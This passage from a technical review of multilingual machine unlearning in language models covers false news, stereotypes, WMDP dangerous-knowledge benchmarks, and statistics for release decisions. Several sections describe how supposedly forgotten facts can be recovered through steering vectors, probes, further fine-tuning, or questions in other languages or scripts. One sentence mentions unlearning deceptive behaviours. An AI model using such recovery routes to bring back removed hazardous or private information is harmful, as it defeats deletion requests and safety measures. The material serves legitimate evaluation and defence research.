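The gains in generated text were smaller. In the six languages of the disclosure test, the share of replies that disclosed something was 2 to 5 percentage points lower with COVER than with three control sets. For Qwen, COVER had the same rate of full disclosure as the set of English, Spanish and Chinese, which had performed worst when measured by probability.

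Skow and colleagues also tried giving some source languages more weight in the unlearning loss. With English, Arabic and Japanese as sources, this cut Qwen's full disclosure from 34.3% to 29.6%. Swapping the Arabic and Japanese weights with each other gave 30.9%, so the exact weights seem to matter little. With Llama, the weights cut full disclosure from 31.8% to 26.3% but raised gibberish from 5.7% to 18.5%.

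The researchers tested COVER on real text with human translations, using 100 news documents in English, Hindi, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Vietnamese. The documents come from LORELEI, a collection for research on languages with few digital resources. When prompts started at the beginning of a document, COVER reduced held-out residual access by 6.1% for Tiny Aya and 2.6% for Qwen. With prompts from the middle of a document, the reductions were 2.0% and 0.9%. Tiny Aya's output for retained documents also moved 5.6 points further from the originals on chrF++, a measure of overlapping characters and words.

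Because the paper gives these gains both in points and as percentages, the starting levels can be calculated. When the source languages were chosen at random and the prompts came from the beginning of a document, Tiny Aya kept about 75% of its access in the held-out languages and Qwen kept about 89%. Unlearning these documents in a few languages therefore had little effect on the others, and choosing the source languages with COVER lowered the figures only to about 71% and 87%.

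## Harmful content: misinformation, stereotypes and dangerous knowledge

Harmful content is harder to define than an invented biography. A false story may enter the training data in a language that the developer never checks. Stereotypes rarely come from a single document, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon overlaps with ordinary science. The aim may also differ from that of a privacy request. Someone who asks for their address to be deleted wants the model to lose that information, but a developer who wants fewer stereotyped answers may accept a model that recognises a stereotype without endorsing it.

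### False news in nine languages

In *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, Lu and Koehn (2024) studied false stories that a model learns in one language. They added a false claim to the summaries of 100 real news stories. One claim was that some works in a museum's exhibition of AI art contain subliminal messages. GPT-4o expanded each real summary into 100 articles and each false one into 20.

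The researchers trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B, each on real articles in English and false articles in one of nine languages: English, German, French, Chinese, Russian, Javanese, Urdu, Hausa or Armenian. This simulates a case where a developer's filters catch harmful text in English but miss it in other languages.

They then asked 100 questions about the false claims in all nine languages. GPT-4 judged whether each reply contained the claim, giving a count out of 100. Because GPT-4 checked for the claim itself, a reply in an unexpected language could still count. Human reviewers checked ten replies for each pair of training and question languages and found no significant difference from GPT-4's judgments.

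The questions are leading. The one about the exhibition asks what "controversial discovery" people made there, which could lead a model to invent a scandal. But a model trained only on the real articles almost never produced the false claims, so zero is a sensible target for this test, though it wasn't for the guessable facts in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*.

When the question was in the same language as the false stories, the models repeated the claim at least 60 times out of 100. When the stories and the question were in different languages, both with plenty of training text, the count often exceeded 40. The paper is inconsistent about how little the claims spread between languages in the weakest case. It reports at least 20 false answers to English questions whatever the language of the stories, but also that stories learned in Hausa came up 82 times in Hausa and at most 11 times in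 any other language. By either figure, a test in English would find only a small part of what the model had learned in Hausa.

### What unlearning removed

Lu and Koehn used gradient difference. Their forget set was made up of newly written articles about the same stories. They stopped unlearning early if the quality of answers about the real news fell by more than 20%. When the false stories were in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers in every question language. The table shows the change in false answers when the stories were in another language.

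| Language of the forget set | Asked in English | Asked in the language of the stories | Other languages with much training text | Other languages with little training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | smaller falls, some rises |
| Language of the stories | +11% | −97% | little change | −84% |
| Twenty other languages | +30% | not reported separately | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half language of the stories | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed |

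A developer who unlearned and tested only in English would see a 90% reduction in false answers but miss nearly half of the false answers in the language where the misinformation originated. More training didn't help in that language.

Unlearning may have worked best when it targeted the language in which the model tended to answer. This could explain why unlearning in English and unlearning in the language of the false stories worked for questions in different languages. When the question was in a language with much training text, 62% of replies about the false stories were at least partly in English. Questions in languages with little training text often got replies in the language of the stories.

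The twenty-language result is a warning about unlearning in the wrong languages, and doesn't show that using many languages is harmful in general. It seems to contradict the translated TOFU experiments, in which adding source languages helped with the languages left out, but its twenty languages excluded both English and the language of the stories. Several, such as Kamba, Aymara and Kabyle, had very little training text. The forget set also only doubled in size, so each language got about a tenth of the data that a single source language had received.

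The percentages are also hard to interpret without the starting counts. A rise from 6 false answers to 13 and a rise from 30 to 65 are both increases of 117%, but the second is a much bigger problem.

In a smaller test, the researchers ran the unlearning in a language close to that of the stories. Unlearning in Dutch cut the false answers in German by 27, but unlearning in Hindi cut those in Urdu by only 3. This result fits Xiang and colleagues' finding that script seemed to matter more than language family, since Hindi and Urdu are very similar in speech but use different scripts.

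Some of the forgetting was probably due to damage to the model's general abilities. Lu and Koehn repeated the procedure on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 and tested it on translated maths and science questions. These are the shares of questions it answered correctly.

| Asked in | Before unlearning | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in the language of the stories | Unlearned in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
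| English | 92% | 85% | 67% | 92% |
| Chinese | 77% | 67% | 30% | 75% |
| Urdu | 64% | 43% | 26% | 63% |
| Hausa | 30% | 27% | 7% | 30% |

Unlearning in both languages removed the most and did the least damage. The researchers suggest that the mixture pushes the model to forget the meaning of the stories instead of general features of a language. That is plausible, but it is surprising that two kinds of training that each damage the model do almost no damage when mixed. The result needs to be repeated with other models.

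The mixture also requires knowing which language the stories came from. The researchers propose identifying it with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The model that had learned the false stories in German had a perplexity of 1.2 on the German articles, compared with 2.2 for the original model. But a developer who had only short questions and answers about the false claims would have picked the wrong language. On those, the same model's perplexity was 6.9 in German and 3.9 in Armenian, and it had also fallen further from the original model's level in Armenian.

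Counting the original false answers doesn't measure what replaced them. A model scores zero whether it gives the true story, refuses to answer or invents a different scandal.

### Stereotypes in ten languages

Farashah and colleagues tested whether unlearning stereotypes in one language spreads to others. They used the same Aya model as in their TOFU study, where forgetting of the biographies had spread only partly. They turned SeeGULL, an English collection of stereotypes about people from 178 countries, into multiple-choice questions in the same ten languages as that study.

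One question describes a person as wealthy and asks who the person is, with five options: Liberian, Unknown, Cocos Island, Algerian and South Korean. "South Korean" is the stereotyped answer and "Unknown" is the desired one, since wealth doesn't reveal where someone comes from. The training penalised the stereotyped answers and rewarded "Unknown". A drift penalty, calculated on TruthfulQA questions, was meant to keep the model's other answers from changing.

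After unlearning in English, the model chose the stereotyped answer substantially less often in all ten languages and chose "Unknown" more often. Both gradient difference with the drift penalty and NPO had this effect. The bar charts show the direction of the shift more clearly than its exact size. The researchers caution that the model's initial bias varied by language, so the final scores alone don't show how much changed.

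They attribute the spread to representations that the languages share. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to choose "Unknown" whenever it is an option, which could easily carry over from one language to another. Their own experience partly supports this, since without the drift penalty the model gave neutral answers even to unrelated questions. The penalty should reduce this, but TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions and don't ask for a person's nationality with "Unknown" as an option.

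Farashah and colleagues found a large rise in neutral answers in Japanese almost regardless of the source language. But for nine of the ten source languages, perplexity on ordinary web text also rose more in Japanese than in any other language, so part of the apparent success could come from broader disruption to the model's Japanese. This comparison between languages is only suggestive, because perplexity depends on how the model splits text into tokens and on its starting level.

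### Has the model forgotten, or does it only decline to answer?

A model that replies "I cannot answer this question" or chooses "Unknown" may have lost the association between the nationality and the trait. It may instead have kept the association but learned to decline questions about stereotypes, or it may have learned to give that answer generally. The original test question can't distinguish between these explanations, but two control questions can help.

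One control repeats the stereotype question without the "Unknown" option. The other keeps the format but gives enough evidence to answer. For example, if the person was born in Seoul and holds only a South Korean passport, the right answer is "South Korean" instead of "Unknown".

| Explanation | Original question | "Unknown" removed | Passport question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost association | Unknown | answers spread over the other options | South Korean |
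| Refusal limited to stereotypes | Unknown | mostly the stereotyped answer | South Korean |
| General habit | Unknown | mostly the stereotyped answer | Unknown |

Clear cases should show these patterns, but a real model may show a mixture. The controls have to run in every language, before and after unlearning, because a model that is weak in Hindi might fail the passport question without having learned any habit.

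A similar check works for false news. If a model declines to say whether the exhibition contained subliminal messages, an evaluator can ask about its interactive section, which was part of the real story. A model that also declines that question has probably learned to avoid the whole subject. Xiang and colleagues' DPO experiments raise the same issue, because their entailment score doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers.

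For stereotypes, a developer may only need the model to refuse reliably, provided it still answers ordinary questions about nationality. For dangerous knowledge, whether the model still contains the information matters more, since further training might undo a refusal.

### A multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge

The usual test for dangerous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Experts wrote its multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, they asked about knowledge that leads up to or is close to hazardous information, and removed sensitive and export-controlled material. An unlearning method should lower accuracy on these questions but not on general tests such as MMLU.

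The number of WMDP questions varies between papers, so scores may not be directly comparable. The 2024 paper gives 4,157, while *ICCU* (2026) lists 3,668, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives about the same number for each subject and scores models by their accuracy on WMDP and MMLU.

Unlike with TOFU, researchers don't have to teach the model the relevant knowledge first. *ICCU* notes that this knowledge overlaps heavily with what models learn in their original training, so researchers apply unlearning to an off-the-shelf model. However, they normally have no retain-only model for comparison, because making one would mean repeating the original training.

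A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 tests of unlearned models on translated versions of WMDP. The results for biographies, false news and stereotypes differ too much to predict what such tests would find. Translated multiple-choice questions would avoid some of the scoring problems of open answers, because the correct option keeps its letter in every language and scoring requires no word segmentation or judge. But a mistranslated technical term could make a question unanswerable, so the translations would need reviewers who know both the subject and the language.

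### When there is little room to fall

On a test with four options, random guessing gets 25% right. If a model starts at 30% in some language, complete forgetting would lower its score by only about five points. Dividing the drop by the distance from chance corrects for this:

normalised drop = (before − after) / (before − 0.25)

This is the share removed from the TOFU experiments, with chance in place of the retain-only score. Here is an invented example.

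| Language | Before | After | Points lost | Normalised drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65% | 30% | 35 | 88% |
| Hindi | 45% | 35% | 10 | 50% |
| Swahili | 30% | 28% | 2 | 40% |

By the scores after unlearning, Swahili looks safest. By the normalised drop, it had the least forgetting.

The formula has a simple interpretation if a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If it knows a share k of the answers, then

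accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75

In English, k falls from 53% to 7%, a loss of 88% of the known answers. But knowledge can be partial. A model that has lost the right answer but can still rule out two wrong options will get half of such questions right.

The correction is most needed when scores are close to chance, but it is also least reliable there. With the 1,273 biology questions, each Swahili score has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is about 3.5 points, so the normalised drop of 40% could be roughly −30% to 110%. Using the same questions before and after unlearning would usually narrow this range, but the denominator is also uncertain. On the 408 chemistry questions, the margin for a single score of 30% is about 4.4 points, almost as large as its distance from chance. As with the TOFU baselines,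 it may be sensible to report "too little knowledge to test".

Chance may also be the wrong target. A retain-only model, which has never seen the hazardous texts, could still answer some questions from ordinary biology and chemistry, so it would probably score above 25%. Reducing accuracy to chance could therefore remove harmless knowledge as well.

A score below chance causes a different problem, because it pushes the normalised drop above 100%. If the English score fell from 65% to 10%, the drop would be 138%. The model might be avoiding answers that it still recognises, or it might always choose the same letter on a test where that letter is rarely correct. If the model writes its replies and the scorer counts refusals as wrong, a model that refuses every question scores 0%, a normalised drop of 163%. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the four letters avoids this, but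 it doesn't measure the behaviour a user sees.

The damage check needs the same correction, since MMLU questions also have four options. *ICCU* pools questions from all 57 MMLU subjects, which can hide damage to the few subjects closest to the target. If every subject had the same number of questions, a fall in accuracy from 65% to 25% in one subject would lower the overall score by only 0.7 points. Separate scores for biology, chemistry and computing subjects in each language would be more informative.

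### Why a question score doesn't measure practical help

WMDP uses multiple-choice questions, which include the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it. The benchmark doesn't directly test whether a model can work out what to do next, write usable explanations, or notice and correct mistakes, all of which someone working on a long task would need. Its questions are also only proxies for hazardous information, so even if accuracy falls to chance, the model may still be able to use hazardous information that the questions don't cover.

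A small change in what a model knows can have a large effect on a long task, or hardly any. Suppose a harmless project requires 20 steps to succeed, each with an independent 95% chance. If that chance falls to 90%, the chance of finishing the project falls from 36% to 12%. But the same fall may make little difference if the user can look up a missing fact or retry a failed step. The multiple-choice score doesn't show which case applies.

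A more direct test would give people a long but harmless task that needs similar skills, and compare how far they get with the original model, with the unlearned model and with no model. A multilingual model would need to be tested this way in more than one language. A model may answer multiple-choice questions correctly in Hausa but be unable to write a clear page of it, so equal accuracy in Hausa and English doesn't necessarily mean that the model is equally helpful in both.

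## Is the information gone or only hidden?

All the metrics so far score a model's replies or the probability it gives to particular answers. A good score suggests that the model doesn't give out the information, at least in response to the test questions, but doesn't establish that the model no longer contains it. Researchers call it suppression when a model still contains information but doesn't express it, and removal when the information is gone.

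Someone who can only type questions may never notice whether information has been removed or only suppressed. Someone with a copy of the model can inspect or alter its internal state, or train it further, and may recover suppressed information. Very low scores can also be a sign of suppression. In the membership-inference tests, NPO made forgotten facts look less familiar than facts the model had never seen, so the model still processed the two differently.

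*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured a similar overshoot on TOFU with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two models assign the same probabilities. The divergence from a retrained model was 0.7 to 1.2 for gradient ascent and NPO, compared with about 0.1 for methods that try to restore the behaviour of a model without the facts. A divergence of 0 would show only that the two models match on the questions the researchers asked.

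### Which layers change

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a vector called its hidden state. After their transfer experiments, Xiang and colleagues used these vectors to find out where in the model unlearning acts. They recorded the hidden state of the last token of each forget-set question, at every layer, in three versions of Qwen: the base model (which had never trained on TOFU), the fine-tuned model and the unlearned model.

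They compared the hidden states by cosine similarity. Comparing a question with its translation in the same model shows how similarly the model represents the two languages. Comparing the same question in the fine-tuned and unlearned models shows how much unlearning changed the hidden state at a given layer.

Unlearning barely changed the similarity between languages in the early and middle layers. The original and unlearned models diverged mainly in the later layers, which turn internal representations into words of a particular language. When Xiang and colleagues compared the same question before and after unlearning, in the language in which the model had learned the facts, the similarity stayed very high for the first two thirds of the layers and then fell sharply. All five languages followed this pattern, though similarity dropped slightly more in the earlier layers for Chinese. The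 researchers take this as evidence that unlearning suppresses facts instead of erasing them.

That evidence is weak on its own. A model that had never learned which genre an author writes in would probably still represent the question and its German translation similarly, so intact early layers don't show that the model still contains the answer. Even unrelated questions had high cosine similarity in the base model. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that similarity doesn't directly measure whether a model retrieves a fact.

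They also projected the hidden states onto the two directions of greatest variance. They argue that if unlearning had removed the facts, the unlearned model's points should lie close to the base model's. The two groups were clearly separate from the earliest layers onward. But the base model had not been trained on any of TOFU, while the unlearned model still retained the facts about 198 of its 200 authors. A retain-only model's points would probably be separate from the base model's too, so this result could occur even after perfect unlearning.

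For most languages, unlearning moved the average hidden state of the forget-set questions by about the same distance at every layer, while the hidden states of individual questions moved further from their old positions in layers near the output. Chinese was an exception, with a large common shift around layers 8 to 18. Unlearning therefore seems to combine a general shift with changes specific to each question. Researchers can try to reverse the general shift, which may be a more useful test of whether the information is still there.

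### Undoing the change

Xiang and colleagues used other facts to estimate the shift that unlearning causes in hidden states. They had a copy of the fine-tuned model unlearn authors from the retain set, then averaged the resulting change in its hidden states on English questions to get a steering vector. They subtracted this vector from the hidden states of the original unlearned model as it answered questions about the authors it was meant to forget. The procedure required no further training and no access to the forgotten answers.

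After DPO, steering recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The steering vector for Qwen came from Chinese questions instead of English ones. The paper gives exact figures by language for three other tests.

| Language | Qwen, DPO | Gemma, gradient ascent | Gemma, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68% | 56% | 69% |
| Chinese | 50% | 81% | 63% |
| German | 42% | 42% | 58% |
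| Russian | 38% | 62% | 66% |
| Turkish | 56% | 52% | 51% |

The paper calls these recovery scores but doesn't state whether they are scores after steering or the share of the lost score that steering restored. The difference matters most for Chinese under gradient ascent. In the transfer experiments, a Gemma model that learned and unlearned the facts in Chinese still scored 51 after unlearning, down from 91. If steering raised that score to 81, it added only 30 points.

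These figures are also upper bounds. The researchers chose the strength and position of the steering using the forget set, to find the most an attacker could recover. With only 40 questions, the best of many settings will look somewhat better than it is. Random vectors of the same size had a much smaller and less consistent effect, but in the Qwen test the researchers applied them with the settings tuned for the real vectors, which favours the real ones.

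Some of the recovered answers could be guesses, since a model that stops refusing will start guessing. Suppose a model scores 95 before unlearning, 5 afterwards and 50 with steering. It seems to have regained half of the 90 points it lost. If a retain-only model would score 12 by guessing, the share that guessing can't explain is (50 − 12)/(95 − 12), or 46%. Xiang and colleagues don't report this control, but Qwen scored as low as 4 or 5 in some languages where it hadn't learned the facts, so guessing probably explains little of the recovery.

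The steering results are therefore much better evidence of suppression than the layer similarities. The vector came from other authors, so the right answers must have come from the model. The lower figures for gradient ascent and NPO on Gemma are also plausible, because DPO trained the model to refuse, and refusal may be easier to undo. But the models in these experiments forgot only two authors at a time, and they had learned the facts by fine-tuning. Xiang and colleagues caution that larger forget sets, and facts from a model's original training, may behave differently.

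### Other routes to the same fact

Steering requires access to a model's internals, but sometimes asking a different question is enough to recover a fact. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, published in October 2026, Lizzo and Heck call each way of getting at a fact an access path, whether it is a translation, a rewording, another script or an extraction attack. Passing a benchmark shows that a model has forgotten the fact along the paths the benchmark tests. Privacy requires the fact to be out of reach along every path in a stated threat model, so a single failure refutes a claim of privacy, but passing any number of tests can't prove it.

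They argue that a result on a fixed benchmark supports only a claim about that benchmark. This is their reply to the objection that broader testing takes too many resources and that a fixed benchmark is a practical standard. They want evaluators to start with the benchmark's own questions, then test translations, rewordings and other scripts, and finally try to recover the facts the model was meant to forget, including by further training.

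Their experiments cover only translations and scripts, with no extraction attacks or membership inference. For deliberate recovery, they cite earlier attacks on models that handle both images and text. The table shows the forget quality of their UNLEARN method after unlearning in English. A forget quality score above 0.1 passes.

| Asked in | Llama 3 | Mixtral | Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.215 | 0.315 |
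| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.177 | 0.248 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.201 | 0.263 |
| Hindi | 0.040 | – | 0.040 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.174 | – | 0.149 |
| Chinese | – | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.046 |
| Romanised Chinese | – | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.153 |

These results are not independent evidence, because they come from the translated TOFU study that Lizzo and Heck published in January, and the cross-lingual figures match. The January paper reported two scores for Mixtral in English, 0.334 and 0.215, and the October paper includes only the lower one.

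The October paper reports that bilingual reviewers passed 93% to 99% of the 400 translated items sampled per language. The romanised versions had slightly more errors than the native-script versions, so translation quality doesn't readily explain their better forgetting scores.

Some failures may reflect damage rather than surviving knowledge. Aya's utility in Hindi fell from 0.39 to 0.26, and Mixtral's in Chinese was only 0.05 before unlearning. Lu and Koehn's experiment gives more direct evidence that knowledge survives, since their models kept repeating false stories in the original language after unlearning in English.

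### Reading hidden states with a probe

A probe is a small model that researchers train on another model's hidden states to find out what information they contain. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a simple version. For each question, the researchers feed the model a right answer and a wrong one and record the hidden state at the last token. They train a linear classifier at each layer to tell right from wrong and pick the layer that does best on a development set. The final measure covers only the right answers in the test set:

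probe score = average of P(correct | hidden state)

The model's own reply plays no part, so a probe can detect information in a model that refuses every question.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses a probe that produces answers instead of judging them. For each layer, the researchers trained a separate copy of an unlearned model's output stage on some of the forget-set answers and tested it on others. They could still recover sensitive information from the hidden states across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and concluded that unlearning mainly stops the output stage from responding to that information. They also point out that a model can fail every multiple-choice question even when a probe can still write out the answers from its hidden states.

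But a probe also learns from its own training data, so one that has seen where an invented author was born may guess her nationality. Researchers therefore need to train the same probe on a retain-only model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) shows how much this matters for a ten-class image classifier. A probe on the original model recognised 98.2% of images from the forgotten class. On a model retrained without that class, it still recognised 45.1%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, presumably because features learned for the other classes helped. After unlearning with a method called SCRUB, the figure was 46.0%, which would look like a serious leak without the retrained model for comparison.

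Another control is to train the probe on unrelated facts that the model knows, then test it on the forget set, so that the probe can't have learned the forgotten answers during its own training. The results below are invented, and are for a probe that chooses between a true and a false answer, where guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Model | Probe trained on forget-set facts | Probe trained on unrelated facts |
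|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95% | 90% |
| Unlearned | 80% | 72% |
| Retain-only | 65% | 53% |

The probe scores 80% on the unlearned model, which is 30 points above chance, but it scores half as far above chance on a model that never learned the facts. When the probe is trained on unrelated facts, (72 − 53)/(90 − 53), or 51%, of the original signal remains.

A probe's accuracy also tells us little unless the probe tests for what unlearning was meant to remove. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), a probe could distinguish two versions of a prompt with 99% accuracy before unlearning and 93% to 99% after. As in Xiang and colleagues' experiments, the early layers changed little, while the late layers changed a lot. But a model can represent the difference between two prompts without keeping the unwanted behaviour. A probe trained to predict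 when the original model would show that behaviour did little better than chance, and the researchers say they can't tell from this result whether a precursor of the behaviour survived.

A probe trained in English may fail in Hindi because it doesn't transfer to Hindi, even if the model still has the facts. Testing the probe in Hindi on facts the model was meant to keep would help distinguish poor transfer from removal. Failing in both languages wouldn't prove removal either, since a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

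### How quickly a model relearns

In a recovery test, researchers train an unlearned model a little further and measure how quickly the forgotten facts return. Almost any model can learn a fact it is trained on, so the result is meaningful only when compared with that of a retain-only model given the same training.

Suppose researchers train both models on the forget set again and test them every 20 updates. These numbers are invented.

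| Updates | Unlearned model | Retain-only model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 10% |
| 20 | 45% | 20% |
| 40 | 70% | 33% |
| 60 | 82% | 47% |
| 80 | 89% | 59% |
| 100 | 93% | 70% |

Before the extra training, the unlearned model looks as if it has forgotten everything. It then reaches 70% after 40 updates, while the retain-only model needs 100:

saving = 1 − 40/100 = 60%

This head start suggests that something about the facts was left in the model. But one model may simply learn faster than the other, so the researchers should also train both on new facts. If the unlearned model needs 120 updates to learn 70% of those and the retain-only model needs 100, unlearning has made the first model a slower learner and hidden part of its head start. The corrected saving is

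1 − (40/100)/(120/100) = 67%

The saving measures speed, so it doesn't mean that the model had kept 67% of the facts.

*Lost but not erased* (2026) used similar controls with speech models that learned German and then switched to another language, like children adopted abroad. These models relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had not been trained on it before. They needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had switched from a different language, so most of the advantage was specific to German. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers.

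*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) compared chess models that had never learned a skill with models that had lost it, some through gradient ascent. Among models matched on general performance, the head start from having once learned the skill depended on how far the removal had lowered it. The paper also found that models that had kept 3% of the relevant training examples needed only a quarter as much training to acquire the skill as models that had kept none, though the 3% group was very small. A retain-only model that has seen a few of the facts in an overlooked translation might likewise relearn them quickly, which would hide the unlearned model's advantage.

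Training both models on one part of the forget set and testing them on the rest is more informative, because the training then doesn't supply the tested answers. If the unlearned model rises from 8% to 40% on the untrained facts and the retain-only model from 10% to 14%, most of the recovered answers must have been in the unlearned model already. A multilingual version would train both models in English and test them in Hindi. The retain-only model is still needed, since facts learned in English can transfer to Hindi in any model.

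A failed recovery test is hard to interpret. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that, on TOFU, how much forgotten material returns depends heavily on the content of the further training. The same model could therefore pass one recovery test and fail another.

A forum post, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, argues that fast relearning is to be expected because training spreads a capability across the weights, so any method that doesn't completely reorganise what the network has learned can only suppress it. That is plausible for broad skills, but an invented author's birthplace may depend on much less of the network. Lizzo and Heck remove a weight component shared across languages, which might come closer to erasing such facts. They measured only forget quality and utility, so it is unclear whether the facts would return after further training.

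### When behaviour may be enough

Hidden traces may not matter much if people can use a model only through a supervised service. Users see the replies but not the hidden states, so they can't steer the model as Xiang and colleagues did. The provider can filter replies, watch for people who ask the same thing in many languages, and fix reported leaks. If the service reliably withholds someone's address, a trace of it in the weights may never harm them.

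This is a reasonable position for many uses, but it has limits. Some services let customers fine-tune a model without having a copy of its weights. The provider's own updates could also bring facts back by accident. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* cites reports of recovery after training on unrelated data. And preventing harm may not satisfy someone with a legal right to deletion. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) argue that there are fundamental mismatches between what unlearning methods do and what people in law and policy hope to achieve with them.

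The argument fails once a developer releases the weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without filters, change its hidden states and train it further in private. The kind of steering that Xiang and colleagues tested requires this access and some knowledge of the subject, but not the forgotten answers. If someone later finds a way to recover the facts, the developer can publish a better version but can't recall existing copies. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal. Making a model refuse more firmly before release may therefore improve every question-based score without making the facts harder to recover.

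## From scores to a release decision

Once a developer has a score for each language, someone has to decide whether the model is fit to release. Suppose the model discloses 2% of the forget-set facts in nine of the ten languages tested and 60% in the tenth, which only 1% of users write in. A retain-only model discloses almost nothing, so nearly every disclosure is a real leak.

plain mean = (9 × 2% + 60%) / 10 = 7.8%

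user-weighted mean = 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 60% = 2.6%

worst-language score = 60%

| Number | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 7.8% | How much leaks in a language picked at random from the ten? |
| User-weighted mean | 2.6% | How much leaks when people ask in the language they normally use? |
| Worst-language score | 60% | How much leaks to someone who picks the most useful language? |

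The user-weighted mean suits accidental harm. If users ask 100,000 questions about the forget set, the model leaks about 2,580 times. The 1,000 questions in the tenth language account for 600 of those leaks.

However, each language's weight should be its share of the questions about these particular facts, not its share of the service's users. If the facts concern someone from a region where most people speak the tenth language, perhaps 70% of the questions about that person will be in that language. The weighted mean is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 2%, or 42.6%. A developer will rarely know these shares, especially for a private person whom few people ask about.

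When people can choose the language, the number of users matters much less, because anyone with a free translation tool can ask a question in the tenth language and translate the reply back. The worst-language score is the right one for this case, but even that can understate the leakage. If each language leaked different facts, someone who tried all ten could collect 78% of the facts. People can also repeat a question. If the model has an independent 5% chance of disclosing a fact each time, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 40% of the time.

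The plain mean is mainly useful for comparing unlearning methods on the same set of languages. Too much forgetting in one language cancels out too little in another, so the mean can hide leaks, as it did for gradient difference in the tests by Skow and colleagues. KSS has a similar weakness, since Hwang and colleagues also average over languages.

### How many questions to ask

A result of zero leaks is much stronger evidence after 300 questions than after ten. The usual way to express this is a 95% upper bound, the highest true leak rate that would still produce so few leaks 5% of the time. If n independent questions produce no leaks, the bound p solves

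(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 300 questions, the bound is 1.0%. Suppose the developer will accept a leak rate of at most 5% in any language. These results are invented.

| Language | Leaks | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 300 | 0% | 1.0% | Pass |
| B | 6 of 300 | 2% | 3.9% | Pass |
| C | 1 of 40 | 2.5% | 11.3% | Ask more questions |
| D | 180 of 300 | 60% | 65% | Fail |

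Languages B and C have similar observed rates, but the 40 questions in C are too few to rule out a 10% leak rate. Treating C as a pass would reward the developer for testing it with fewer questions.

Testing each of the 174 language-script combinations in Skow and colleagues' benchmark with 300 questions would take 52,200 questions. This gives 95% confidence for each language separately, but not for all of them at once. If every language had a true leak rate of 1%, about eight or nine of the 174 would show no leaks in 300 questions. A developer who finds no leaks would need about 812 questions per language, or about 141,000 in total, to be 95% confident about all of them at once. Covering all 30,276 routes with 300 questions each would take about nine million questions.

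These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same person usually aren't. If unlearning failed for one fact about a person, it probably failed for others, because the model may link them all to the person's name. Suppose the 300 questions cover 20 facts about each of 15 people. If each person's facts always leaked or stayed hidden together, the test would amount to 15 observations, and zero leaks would give an upper bound of 18% instead of 1%.

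Most cases fall somewhere between these extremes. A common approximation is

effective number of questions = N / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where N is the number of questions, m the number per person, and ρ the correlation between the results for two questions about the same person. With N = 300, m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the effective number is about 63 and the upper bound is 4.7%. Rewordings of one question raise the same problem, usually with a higher correlation. Asking about 12 facts in 25 ways each is a good test of wording, but it covers only 12 facts.

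Skow and colleagues allowed for this dependence in their test of Hindi scripts. They had 318 facts about 20 authors and calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the authors instead of the individual facts. Many forget sets are too small for a tight bound even if the facts are independent. The smallest in *Knowledge Beyond Language* has 38 facts, so a perfect result in one language would still give an upper bound of 7.6%, and a higher one if the facts concern only a few people.

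A real removal request may involve one person and five facts, so a developer can't ask 300 independent questions about it. They can check all five facts in many languages and wordings, which tests the unlearning for that request. To support a claim that the unlearning procedure works in general, they need to try it on many people. Asking one question about each of 300 people gives more evidence about the procedure than asking 20 about each of 15, though it takes more work to set up.

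### Finding the worst language

The worst-language score tends to overstate leakage because it comes from the language with the unluckiest result. Suppose all 174 languages have a true leak rate of 2% and the developer asks 100 questions in each. Chance alone will usually make the worst one appear to leak 6% or 7%. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of languages tested, so it isn't fair to compare the worst score from 174 languages with the worst from ten.

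The simplest correction is to find the worst few languages with one set of questions and measure their leak rates with another. The second set should cover different people if possible, because rewordings of the first set may repeat the same chance results. If a language's leak rate drops from 7% to 2% on the second set, that would suggest the first result was mostly noise. A rate that is still 58% after first measuring 60% would confirm a serious leak.

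Noise may also explain some of the variety in Skow and colleagues' list of worst languages. Under gradient difference, no language came last in more than four of their 70 models, and in 12 models no eligible language stayed above the retain-only level. Developers therefore get less guidance from earlier tests on which languages to check after gradient difference than after RMU, where Russian came last far too often to be chance.

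Testing only a few languages creates the opposite risk, because the test may leave out the worst one. If one of 174 languages has a serious leak, a random sample of ten has a 6% chance of including it. If five languages leak, the chance of including at least one is 26%. Raising that chance to 95% requires a sample of about 78.

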